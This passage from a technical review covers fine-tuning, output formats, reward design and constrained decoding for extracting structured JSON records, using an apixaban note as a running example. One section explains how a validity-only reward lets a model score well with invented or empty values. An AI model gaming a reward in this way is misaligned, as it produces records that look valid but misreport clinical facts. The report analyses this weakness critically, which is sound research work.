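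The F1 score in this study treats a missing key as an empty value, so most format errors barely affect it. For example, untuned Llama 3.1 8B often copied the whole transaction line into an eleventh field, which made 68.8% of its records invalid but left the other fields intact. The F1 gains in the table are therefore mostly gains in content, and the improvement in format is additional. This holds even for Gemma 3 270M, whose untuned output never parsed with the template. Without the template, 91.7% of its outputs parsed, but its F1 was still only 0.5%.

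The share of fully correct records is a better measure of the combined effect. Fine-tuning raised it from 47.3% to 91.7% for Qwen3.5 4B without the template. The tuned 0.8B model reached 87.6% with its best set-up, and the 270M model reached 73.1%.

Model size still matters for the difficult fields. Every tuned model scored at least 98% on the two-letter state code, but on street addresses the 270M model scored 75.4% and the 8B model 94.9%. A higher LoRA rank made little difference. Rank 32 scored 0.07 points higher than rank 8 on one model, though the runs also used different learning rates.

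All these scores are slightly too high, because Huang and colleagues saved 12 versions of each model during training and reported the one that did best on the test set. This selection can't explain gains of 20 points or more.

### The choice of output format

Anyone who fine-tunes a model can also choose the format it learns, and convert the output to JSON afterwards with ordinary code. Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Lost in Formatting*, tested how much this choice matters. They trained eight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, six of them small, on six datasets in six formats. That makes 288 combinations. The task was always to find passages and label them. For the sentence "Apixaban caused bleeding.", the formats look like this:

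```
JSON:      [{"entity_type": "Chemical", "entity_span": "Apixaban"},
            {"entity_type": "Disease", "entity_span": "bleeding"}]
Tuples:    ((Apixaban; Chemical) (bleeding; Disease))
Free text: 'Apixaban' is an entity of type 'Chemical';
           'bleeding' is an entity of type 'Disease';
XML:       <Chemical> Apixaban </Chemical> caused
           <Disease> bleeding </Disease> .
Inline:    Apixaban|B-Chemical caused|O bleeding|B-Disease .|O
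Column:    Apixaban B-Chemical
           caused O
           bleeding B-Disease
           . O
```

In the inline and column formats, the model copies every word and labels it. "B" marks the beginning of a passage, "I" marks its continuation, and "O" marks a word outside any passage. Someone who has the sentence can get the same information from any of the six formats.

Ravikumar and colleagues trained with LoRA on top of 4-bit weights. The prompt contained only the text, with no instructions. They used greedy decoding and counted a passage as correct only if both its wording and its label matched exactly. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the eight models.

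| Dataset | JSON | Tuples | Free text | XML | Inline | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2005 (events in news) | 70.8 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 74.6 |
| PHEE (drug effects) | 69.0 | 69.6 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| OntoNotes (names) | 87.5 | 88.4 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals, diseases) | 69.5 | 63.8 | – | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| SpRL-2012 (spatial descriptions) | 82.7 | 82.7 | 81.7 | 79.8 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
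| NounAtlas (roles around nouns) | 59.5 | 62.1 | 62.3 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 59.5 |

This report omits the free-text entry for BC5CDR because the eight published scores are probably a mistake. For all eight models, the free-text score equals the average of the JSON and tuple scores to two decimal places, and separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

No format was best across all 48 combinations of model and dataset. JSON, the usual choice, came first in only 3. On most datasets the formats differ by a few points, and with one run per combination, a difference of about one point may be chance.

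The format made a large difference on BC5CDR. Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.0 with tuples and 89.7 with inline labels, and Phi-3.5-mini showed a gap of 40 points. The texts in this dataset average 188 words and 19 labelled passages, far more than those in the other datasets. Ravikumar and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. A model that writes only a list can skip a passage without considering it. Smaller models also got stuck repeating the same entry until they reached the length limit.

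Their precision and recall figures suggest that repetition caused most of the drop in performance. (Precision is the share of extracted passages that are right, and recall is the share of true passages found.) Llama's recall fell from 89.3% with inline labels to 78.1% with tuples, while its precision fell much further, from 90.1% to 31.6%. The recall figures also cast doubt on the statement in the paper's introduction that changing the format made a model miss over 40% of the entities in BC5CDR. The lowest recall in the table for that dataset is 63.4%, which means 36.6% were missed.

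Labelling every word is less useful when there is little to find. The lists did better on PHEE, which has about one short passage per sentence. With the word-by-word formats, the Qwen models often labelled a passage too early in the sentence. A record with five fields resembles PHEE more than BC5CDR, so JSON is a reasonable target for the apixaban schema. Tagged text may be worth testing for listing every medication in a long discharge letter, although it takes longer to generate.

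Larger models were generally less sensitive to the format, but Mistral 7B was unusually stable for its size. It also had the best average rank of the eight models, ahead of two models with 32 billion parameters. The best format may depend on the model. In the earlier scientific-text study, GPT-3 did better on the dopant task with English sentences than with JSON, while Llama-2 did slightly better with JSON.

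### Rewarding valid output

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score outputs, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs a correct record for every example. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This approach is attractive because a schema validator can do the scoring automatically.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 JSON schemas from the web and kept 3,746 of them for testing. If the model writes $K$ answers with scores $r_1$ to $r_K$, each answer's advantage is its score minus the average of the others:

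$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. If all the answers fail a difficult schema and score zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Lu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for the share of the output that was correct, and added a score from a second model trained alongside the first. They also let the model write comments about the structure before the fields. A program must remove these comments before strict parsing. In a short test on Llama 3.2 3B, the comments helped more than the partial credit.

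The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent.

| Task | Untuned | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex schemas | 64.3 | 74.6 | 90.5 |
| Custom formats | 33.1 | 46.6 | 78.7 |
| Escaped characters | 12.0 | 60.6 | 69.9 |
| All schema tasks | 36.5 | 60.6 | 79.7 |
| School maths, answered in JSON | 95.9 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Calling software tools | 24.1 | 52.7 | 70.1 |

The 3B model also improved most on the schema tasks with reinforcement learning, reaching 72.5%, but supervised training worked better for tool calling (64.1% against 57.0%).

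For extraction, these numbers have a serious limitation. The schema tasks asked the model to fill each schema with random content, apart from a few prescribed strings. Invented values were therefore correct, whereas in extraction they are the error that matters most. With a reward for validity alone, the following answer to the apixaban note would score as well as the right one:

```json
{"age": 0, "drug": "", "dose_mg": 0,
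 "start_date": "2000-01-01", "blood_pressure": ""}
```

Stricter rules could exclude an age of zero or an empty name, but the model could satisfy them with other invented values. The reward also gives no further training signal once every answer the model writes is valid, because the advantage formula then gives zero for every answer, whether the values are right or wrong.

Adding the correct values to the reward helps, though the details matter. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a 1.5B model to turn documents into JSON with this reward:

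$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{matching fields}}{\text{all fields}} + \frac{\text{shorter length}}{\text{longer length}}\right)$$

The lengths in the formula are those of the model's object and the reference object. Output that doesn't parse scores zero, but an apixaban record with the right keys and length and five wrong values still scores 0.5. Early in training, when most answers fail to parse, such a record could easily be the best in its group, and training would then make it more likely. As the model improves, the term for matching fields should favour correct records, which score 1.

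The reward in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that read images, avoids this problem. It multiplies the share of fields that match the reference by 1 if the output satisfies the schema and by 0.8 if it doesn't. A valid record with every value wrong therefore scores 0, while a fully correct one with an extra key scores 0.8. However, every training example again needs a reference record. The researchers also suspect that their 3B model would have learned more from the outputs of much stronger models than from its own attempts.

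*RL-Struct* (2025) combines several rewards and tests the effect of removing each one. Without the reward for valid syntax, the output often failed to parse, and without the reward for structure, it lacked required keys.

### New schemas and changed prompts

A hospital that tunes a model to extract the five apixaban fields may later want a sixth, for how often the patient takes the drug. Lu and colleagues' results show that a model can learn to follow schemas it hasn't seen, but they trained on about 37,000 different schemas. Huang and colleagues trained on only one and caution that their results may not carry over to other extraction tasks. An adapter that has only produced five keys might well leave out the sixth. It is safer to add the new field to the training records and train again, which takes few resources once the records exist.

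Training one model on many tasks doesn't guarantee good results on each. When Liu and colleagues trained a single model on all four kinds of report, it averaged 85.5%, compared with 90.0% for separate models. On kidney reports it scored 73.6%, no better than the untuned model's 75.0%.

The effect of changing the prompt after training is largely unknown. At Mastercard, the choice between the two prompts mattered much less after training than before, but each tuned model was tested with the same prompt it was trained on. Ravikumar and colleagues' models learned their tasks from the bare text, with no instructions. This shows that a tuned model can do its task without instructions, so an instruction added later, such as a new rule for missing values, might have little effect. Until somebody tests this, it is best to keep the exact prompt and chat template used in training.

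Tuning can also weaken other skills. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, supervised training on schemas alone cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on school maths from 95.9% to 78.4%. When the training data also included conversations, reasoning problems and tool calls, the score fell only to 89.5%. The loss matters less for a hospital that uses LoRA, because it can switch the adapter off for other work.

The training records also need to include examples of the correct output when a value is missing. Huang and colleagues' data includes these, since most transaction lines lack several of the ten fields. Ravikumar and colleagues removed texts with nothing to extract from two of their datasets, so a model trained on those gets no examples of an empty answer. For the apixaban schema, the training set should include notes that lack a blood pressure or a start date, with null for the missing value in the record.

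## How constrained decoding enforces a schema

Fine-tuning makes a malformed record unlikely but can't rule one out. Constrained decoding changes the model's token probabilities during generation without changing its weights. Before the model chooses each token, software called an engine works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record and blocks all the others.

### From the schema to the next token

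The usual procedure has five steps. Steps 1 to 3 happen once per schema, and steps 4 and 5 happen for every token.

1. The engine translates the schema into a regular expression or a grammar. Both are sets of rules that describe which texts are allowed.
2. It turns the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that reads text one character at a time. The automaton's current state records how far into the rules the text has got.
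3. For each state, the engine lists the tokens that may come next. Some engines leave this until generation.
4. During generation, the engine gives every token outside the current list a probability of zero. This is the mask.
5. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, picks a token and moves the automaton to its new state.

A simplified regular expression for the apixaban schema begins like this:

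```
\{"age":-?(0|[1-9][0-9]*),"drug":"[^"\\]*","dose_mg": ...
```

The key names and most of the punctuation match literally. The part after `"age":` matches any whole number, and `[^"\\]*` matches any run of characters other than quotation marks and backslashes. The expression also requires the keys to appear in a fixed order, though JSON allows any order.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define an allowed token as one that leaves at least one way to finish a valid text. If $V$ is the vocabulary and the model has written $y_1 \ldots y_{t-1}$, the set of allowed tokens is

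$$A_t = \{\, v \in V : y_1 \ldots y_{t-1}\, v\, z \text{ is valid for some text } z \,\}$$

Let $p(v)$ be the model's own probability for token $v$ at this step. The new probability is

$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{a \in A_t} p(a)} & \text{if } v \in A_t \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The engine sets the raw scores of blocked tokens to minus infinity before the software turns scores into probabilities. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) point out in *XGrammar* that this preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens. If one allowed token was three times as likely as another before blocking, it still is afterwards.

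The table traces some of the first steps for the apixaban record, with invented probabilities.

| Written so far | Model's candidates | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Code fence 0.60, `{` 0.30, `Here` 0.10 | `{` 1.00 |
| `{"` | `patient` 0.55, `age` 0.45 | `age` 1.00 |
| `{"age":` | `"` 0.50, `6` 0.45, `7` 0.05 | `6` 0.90, `7` 0.10 |
| `{"age":6` | `4` 0.90, `years` 0.06, `,` 0.04 | `4` 0.96, `,` 0.04 |

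The mask removes the code fence, the wrong key and the quotation mark that would have made the age a string. In the last row it blocks "years" but allows the comma, because 6 is also a valid whole number and the mask contains no information about the patient.

With greedy decoding, masking changes the choice only when it blocks the model's most probable token, as in the first three rows. Masking also applies to the token that ends the output, so the model can't stop before the closing brace or add a comment after it.

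### Listing the allowed tokens in advance

The simplest engine would test every token in the vocabulary at every step, which means about 128,000 tests per step for Llama 3 and about 262,000 for Gemma 3. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) proposed doing the tests before generation starts, and they built the method into a Python library called Outlines.

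Their automaton has five parts: a finite set of states $Q$, an alphabet $\Sigma$, a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each state and character, a start state $q_0$, and a set $F$ of states in which the text may end. *Outlines* reads each token through the automaton from every state that accepts its first character. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) writes the result for a state $q$ compactly:

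$$V_{\text{valid}}(q) = \{\, w \in V : \delta^*(q, w) \in Q_{\text{live}} \,\}$$

Here $\delta^*$ reads a whole token instead of a single character, and $Q_{\text{live}}$ contains the states from which the automaton can still reach an end state.

Willard and Louf illustrate this with decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, every token except "A" is allowed. If the model picks ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain allowed. If it picks "1", all four are still allowed. During generation, the engine looks up the list of allowed tokens for the current state, which on average takes the same time however large the vocabulary is.

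### Tokens that cross boundaries

A model's tokens often don't line up with the units of a grammar. After the model writes `"apixaban`, a single token `","` may close the value, add the comma and open the next key. An engine that blocked this token would force the model to write the same text in smaller tokens, a split that may be less common in its training data. An engine that checked only the token's first character would make the worse mistake of also accepting `"}`, which closes the record with three fields missing.

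An automaton that reads characters avoids both errors because it keeps checking the token's characters past the boundary. The problem returns when an engine first groups the text into units such as strings and commas. According to Dong and colleagues, Outlines checked only the most recent unit when using grammars, which could lead to wrong decisions about tokens that span several units. XGrammar works with bytes because a character such as "é" is stored as more than one byte, and a token can contain only some of those bytes.

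JSON allows spaces and line breaks between elements, but a schema doesn't specify where to put them, so each decoding engine has its own rule. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) notes that the same schema can therefore produce different outputs in different engines. In its tests, Llama 3 scored 0.73 on a schema task with Outlines and 0.69 with XGrammar, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spacing.

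### Why nesting needs a stack

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't track an unlimited number of open brackets. It is enough for the apixaban record, which has only one level. But if a schema for discharge letters allows each section to contain further sections of the same kind, the engine has to track how many are open and what each one still requires.

The engine tracks nesting with a stack, adding an entry when an object or list opens and removing it when that object or list closes. The top entry shows which closing bracket must come next. An automaton with a stack is a pushdown automaton, and the rules it follows form a context-free grammar, in which a rule may refer to itself. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes one way to convert a schema into such a grammar. Fixed fields become a chain of rules, a variable-length list becomes a rule that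 refers to itself, and alternatives and references get their own rules.

The stack makes it harder to prepare the lists of tokens beforehand, because it can grow without limit and its possible states can't all be listed. Whether a token is valid sometimes depends on entries below the top of the stack. For example, the token `}}` is valid only if two objects are open and both are complete.

The main open engines deal with this in different ways:

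| Engine | Form of the rules | When it finds the allowed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | Regular expression | Before generation, for every state |
| llama.cpp | Grammar with a stack | At each step, by checking the whole vocabulary |
| XGrammar | Grammar with a stack | Mostly before generation, the rest at each step |
| Guidance | Grammar with a parser | At each step, with shortcuts |

Outlines is therefore slow to start with a new schema, while llama.cpp starts quickly but takes longer per token. XGrammar relies on the fact that the top of the parser's stack is usually enough to determine whether a token is allowed. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary and a grammar for general JSON, only 1,134 tokens required checking the whole stack. Dong and colleagues reduced that number to 120 by also precomputing what can follow each grammar rule.

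These and other improvements cut the time to compute a mask from 65.8 milliseconds to 0.018. The processor can also prepare the mask while the graphics card runs the model. In one serving program, Llama 3.1 8B took 6.3 milliseconds per token with a schema and 6.2 without.

### JSON mode and schema enforcement

Strict JSON mode uses the same masking method with a looser grammar that accepts any valid JSON. It blocks preambles, code fences and missing commas, but it allows `{"patient_age": "64"}` because that is valid JSON. The engine blocks a wrong key or type only when it enforces the full schema.

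Li and colleagues compared the two on 99 short tasks, each with its own schema. The table gives the percentage of outputs under greedy decoding that exactly matched the reference object.

| Model | No constraint | JSON grammar | Schema grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64.7 | 64.7 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 28.3 | 29.3 | 56.6 |

With 99 tasks, one percentage point is about one task, so each model gained at most one task with the JSON grammar. The smallest model gained 28 with the schema grammar. The scoring program removed code fences before checking the outputs, which gave the unconstrained outputs some help. The gain from the JSON grammar would probably have been larger under a strict parser. The results in the last column used only the JSON grammar for five schemas that the team couldn't convert.

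A programmer can easily confuse the two modes because both produce parseable output, and a capable model in JSON mode may return the right keys for days before leaving one out.

### The LLaMA-2 clinical study

In their 2024 study of five clinical features in 500 patient histories, Wiest and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 produced defective JSON when they relied on prompting alone, though they don't say how often. They therefore switched to llama.cpp, a program for running models on modest hardware, and used its grammar to force valid JSON.

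The grammar also required the model to write an excerpt from the history before answering "true" or "false" for each feature. When only the prompt had asked for this order, the 7B model's accuracy on ascites fell by 25 percentage points, though its accuracy on liver cirrhosis rose by 15. The researchers found no harm when the grammar enforced the order. Unlike the source-copying constraints described earlier, the grammar did not force the model to copy the excerpt exactly, because the excerpt was an ordinary text field.

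The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each model size. The prompts without an example included definitions of the features.

| Feature | 7B | 13B | 70B | 7B, one example | 13B, one example | 70B, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cirrhosis | 71 | 99 | 96 | 67 | 77 | 98 |
| Ascites | 78 | 98 | 95 | 94 | 76 | 99 |
| Abdominal pain | 71 | 86 | 95 | 33 | 73 | 92 |
| Shortness of breath | 79 | 88 | 94 | 89 | 91 | 94 |
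| Confusion | 87 | 87 | 93 | 84 | 79 | 93 |

The 70B model was the most consistent, but without an example the 13B model did better on cirrhosis and ascites, the two features that doctors named explicitly. Adding a worked example helped the 7B model with ascites but made it much worse on abdominal pain, which it then reported in 82% of the patients who didn't have it.

Accuracy also overstates performance on rare conditions. Only 20 of the 500 patients had ascites, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 96% of the time. The 70B model without an example scored 95%. It found 19 of the 20 cases, but more than half of its positive answers were wrong. The grammar had no effect on such errors because it accepts both "true" and "false".

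Newer small models rely less on constrained decoding to produce valid structure. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) found that Qwen3 4B satisfied the schema on all 14 test tasks without constraints, while four other models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters needed Outlines or XGrammar to raise compliance from 79–93% to 100%.

### JSONSchemaBench: which schemas the engines can handle

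Fourteen tasks cover little of the variety in the schemas people use. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas from GitHub, cloud software configuration files, the *Washington Post* and other sources. It tested six engines: Guidance, Outlines, llama.cpp, XGrammar, and OpenAI's and Gemini's built-in engines.

Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which the model then produces a valid output. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it measures how far a user can trust an engine that has accepted a schema.

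The open engines ran with Llama 3.2 1B, greedy decoding and two examples in the prompt. Each engine had 40 seconds to prepare a schema and another 40 to generate the output. The table shows empirical coverage in per cent. The last three columns are for schemas from GitHub, grouped by number of fields.

| Engine | Function signatures | 10–30 fields | 30–100 fields | 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
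| None | 90 | 65 | 38 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 86 | 69 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 95 | 75 | 57 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 79 | 52 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 59 | 29 | 3 |

For simple schemas, the choice of engine hardly mattered. For the largest ones, even the best engine produced a valid output less than half the time. Outlines did worse than no engine on the GitHub schemas, mainly because it timed out. Lists with a minimum or maximum length could take it anywhere from 40 seconds to 10 minutes.

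OpenAI's engine covered only 29% of the schemas with 10 to 30 fields, but its compliance rate for that group was 97% because it rejected most of the schemas it couldn't enforce. Rejection is inconvenient, but it lets the programmer find out about the problem immediately.

An engine that accepts a schema and ignores part of it is more dangerous. Geng and colleagues tested for this failure with the official JSON Schema test suite, which contains valid and invalid objects for each feature of the language. They counted how many of 43 test categories had at least one failure of each type.

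| Failure | Outlines | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine rejects the schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Engine blocks a valid object | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Engine allows an invalid object | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar rarely rejected a schema, but in 38 categories it allowed output that the schema forbids. In such cases, compliance depends on the model, so the program still needs a validator.

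The date is the weak point of the apixaban schema. The version of XGrammar in the benchmark did not support the "format" keyword, and an engine that ignores it accepts "12 March 2024", as many validators do. All four open engines listed support for "pattern", so a pattern of four digits, two digits and two digits is safer, although it would still accept impossible dates such as the 99th day of a month.

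Guidance was also the fastest. These are the median results for function signatures with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Engine | Preparation (s) | Time per token (ms) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4 | 1.08 |
| Guidance | under 0.01 | 6.4 | 0.50 |
| llama.cpp | 0.05 | 30.0 | 1.47 |
| Outlines | 3.48 | 30.3 | 4.84 |

Guidance was faster than the unconstrained model because it doesn't have to run the model for every token. After `{"age":64,` the schema permits only the key "drug", so the engine can insert it directly. Guidance inserted about 16 of 42 tokens this way. XGrammar couldn't run on the same serving program, but on another one it took 66.8 milliseconds per token, compared with 36.9 for Guidance.

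The benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's own repository, which is a possible conflict of interest when Guidance ranks first. The benchmark tested November or December 2024 versions of all the open engines, and their developers have changed them since.

### What has changed since

Newer work has mostly made the engines faster. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pushdown automaton with an Earley parser, which handles ambiguous grammars better. It also prepares many of its lists only when the model reaches the states that need them. It compiles most of the JSONSchemaBench schemas in under a millisecond.

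The parser-stack method that Li and colleagues published in August 2026 goes further by sorting all possible stacks into a limited number of classes beforehand and preparing a mask for each class. With Llama 3 and JSON schemas, finding the mask took 2.3 microseconds per token, compared with 72.7 for LLGuidance, the engine inside Guidance. Preparation took about 28 seconds per schema. A hospital that extracts the same five fields from thousands of notes would soon make up that time, but the gain would be small because even 73 microseconds is only about 1% of the time an 8B model needs for a token. The difference matters more for very small models and for servers that handle many requests at once.

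Published speeds are hard to compare. The same August paper measured XGrammar at about 26,000 microseconds per token on its JSON schemas, whereas XGrammar's developers had reported less than 40 on theirs. The two tests used different schemas and computers, so it makes sense to time an engine on one's own schema.

There is less recent evidence on schema coverage. In *STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026), XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 schemas (94%) for spreadsheet-based reports. The other 53 used unsupported keywords. These schemas differ from those in JSONSchemaBench, so the result doesn't show how much XGrammar has improved. Constrained decoding lowered throughput by 15% in this test.

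### When the guarantee fails

The output satisfies the schema if the engine encodes the whole schema, the server applies the mask at every step, and the model reaches the end token. This holds for any model size and prompt, but the extracted values can still be wrong.

The most common exception is probably truncation. Willard and Louf's algorithm stops after a fixed number of tokens even if the end token hasn't appeared, and serving programs do the same. The program then returns only the beginning of a valid record. This often happens because the model repeats itself in a loop, which the mask can't prevent because text like "apixaban twice daily twice daily" is an acceptable string at any length. Setting a "maxLength" for each text field limits how long a loop can run, if the engine supports it. But a model stuck in a loop will then fill the field up to the limit, producing a valid record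 with the wrong text in that field.

The second weakness is that some schema features are unsupported. XGrammar accepted the 798 schemas, but Qwen3 4B's outputs satisfied only about 95% of them, 3 points more than without constrained decoding. The remaining failures could come from truncated outputs or from rules that the engine accepted but did not fully enforce.

Reported rates of 100% can also depend on what the researchers counted. With XGrammar-2, the share of valid function calls rose from 22% to 100% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 52% to 100% for Llama 3.1 70B. These figures apply only when the model makes a call. If it answers in prose when it should have made one, there is no call to check against the schema.

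Sometimes the server doesn't apply the mask at all. *LEAF* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used three small models to extract 35 symptoms from records of traditional Chinese medicine. For each symptom, the model had to choose "present", "absent" or "not mentioned" and describe its severity. The models ran on vLLM with its JSON constraint in place.

In a trial on 21 cases, all of Qwen2.5 14B's outputs were valid. So were Phi-4's, but only after the researchers removed a code fence from some of them. BianCang, a 7B model trained further on Chinese medicine, produced valid output for 19 cases (90%). On all 3,253 records, 96% to 100% of the outputs were valid, depending on the model.

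BianCang's failures could be truncated outputs, since a record with 35 symptoms is long, but truncation can't explain the code fences. A backtick is never a valid first character of a JSON object, so a working mask would have given it a probability of zero. For those requests, the constraint must have been inactive or not applied to the start of the answer. Luo and colleagues don't identify the cause. A server might, for example, ignore a setting whose name has changed between versions and return an ordinary answer without an error message.

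This fault is easy to miss with a good model, because most of its outputs look right anyway. One test is to ask for a poem about the sea with the apixaban schema switched on. If the reply is a poem, the server isn't enforcing the schema. If the reply is a record with five fields, the mask is working, whatever the fields contain.

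## How constrained decoding affects the extracted values

A working mask guarantees the form of a record, but it can also change the values. When the mask blocks the token the model would have generated, the model continues from a different one, and everything it writes after that may also be different.

### How a mask can spoil a date

Suppose the apixaban schema requires a start date written as four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens. The prompt doesn't mention this format, so the model tends to copy "12 March 2024" from the note. Say it assigns a probability of 0.9 to starting with "1" and 0.1 to starting with "2", as in "2024-03-12". Without the constraint, only 1% of the outputs starting with "1" would fit the pattern, compared with all of those starting with "2".

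The mask checks only whether the output so far can still be completed to match the pattern. The pattern allows a year that begins with 1, so the mask permits both "1" and "2" as the first digit, and sampling picks "1" 90% of the time. After "12", the model would next write a space and the month, but the mask blocks this, so the model has to add more digits. The result may be "1203-20-24", which matches the pattern but puts the parts of the correct date, 2024-03-12, in the wrong places.

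A sounder rule would take the model's own probabilities for complete outputs, discard the invalid outputs and rescale the rest:

$$P(\text{starts with 1} \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1} = \frac{0.009}{0.109} \approx 0.08$$

The date should start with "1" about 8% of the time. Greedy decoding does even worse than sampling because it always picks "1".

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the general formula. Let $p(v)$ be the model's probability for the next token $v$, and let $c(v)$ be the probability that the model, without a mask, would complete the text validly after $v$. The correct probability is then

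$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)\, c(v)}{\sum_{u} p(u)\, c(u)}$$

Masking replaces $c(v)$ with 1 if any valid ending exists and with 0 otherwise. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that masking one step at a time therefore samples from a different distribution than the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs.

Not every blocked token causes this distortion. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, use the term "feasible mass" for the total probability $\alpha_t$ that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step $t$. For a valid output $y$,

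$$p_{\text{masked}}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_n}$$

In the date example, the feasible mass along the path that starts with "1" falls to 0.01, so masking multiplies the probability of those dates by 100. But if the mask blocks a code fence at the first token, it divides the probability of every valid record by the same number, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Masking risks changing the extracted values when it affects some valid records more than others, which mostly happens in fields with a pattern or a list of allowed values. An ordinary text field accepts nearly anything, so the mask rarely blocks tokens there.

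The date is easy to fix. Stating the format in the prompt makes the model more likely to start with "2", and a pattern that begins with "20" prevents it from starting with "1".

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues demonstrate the distortion with binary strings. They asked Mixtral 8x7B for one ending in 1, and without a constraint it complied about 90% of the time. When they masked the output with a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. Once an output began with 0, the grammar allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) applies the same grammar to a model that assigns every string the same probability. Masking produces 00000 half the time, though it should produce each of the 17 valid strings equally often.

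Park and colleagues call the task of sampling with the correct probabilities grammar-aligned decoding. Their method, ASAp, learns from repeated attempts. It starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask blocks. In the date example, if the first attempt started with "1", ASAp would record that 99% of the probability after it was invalid. The second attempt would then start with "1" only about 8% of the time.

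Real grammars take much longer to learn. Park and colleagues used Mistral 7B to draw 2,000 samples for each of 36 programming and parsing problems, and on some of them ASAp's probabilities had barely moved towards the correct ones after all 2,000. ASAp gave the right program 1,588 times on one problem, where masking gave it 12 times, but on another ASAp gave it 69 times and masking 363. The two methods solved roughly the same set of problems. ASAp's first sample is also no better than one from ordinary masking, and a hospital normally takes only one output per note.

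On four datasets, *AdapTrack* (2025) stayed closer to the model's own distribution than masking or ASAp did. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to work under its grammar. The reward combines how likely the output is given the input with how likely the input is given the output, so training needs no reference records. The method improved greedy constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes, without slowing generation.

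*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a simple exact method called rejection sampling, which generates without a mask and discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. A retry loop does the same thing if it uses sampling, leaves the prompt unchanged and has no limit on attempts. Rejection sampling takes too many attempts when valid outputs are rare, but a small model that satisfies the schema 95% of the time needs only about 1.05 attempts per note. One could therefore run such a model without a mask and switch the mask on only for notes that keep failing.

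If a schema has only an answer field, the model has to output a value without first writing out its reasoning. Grammar-aligned decoding doesn't solve this second problem, because it corrects the probabilities but leaves the schema unchanged. Much of the disagreement about constrained decoding is about this problem.

### Two studies from 2026 with opposite results

Chavan found that constraints brought all five tested models to full schema validity, and also scored the content of the outputs in per cent.

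| Model | No constraint | Outlines | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 87.1 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.1 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

With XGrammar, four of the five models improved, and Qwen3 4B had nothing to gain. There were only 14 tasks, so each is worth about 7 points. The two Llama models had each failed the schema on three tasks, and each gained about 21 points. Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini had each failed it on one task and gained about 7. XGrammar therefore seems to have turned invalid outputs into correct ones without making the other outputs worse.

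This is encouraging for extraction, but only three of the tasks were extraction: a business card, a receipt and a log entry. Another eight had no expected values, so any valid output presumably counted as correct. Without the mask, two models scored zero on the receipt because they wrote prices as `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"` instead of a bare number. The values were already right, and the mask corrected only their type.

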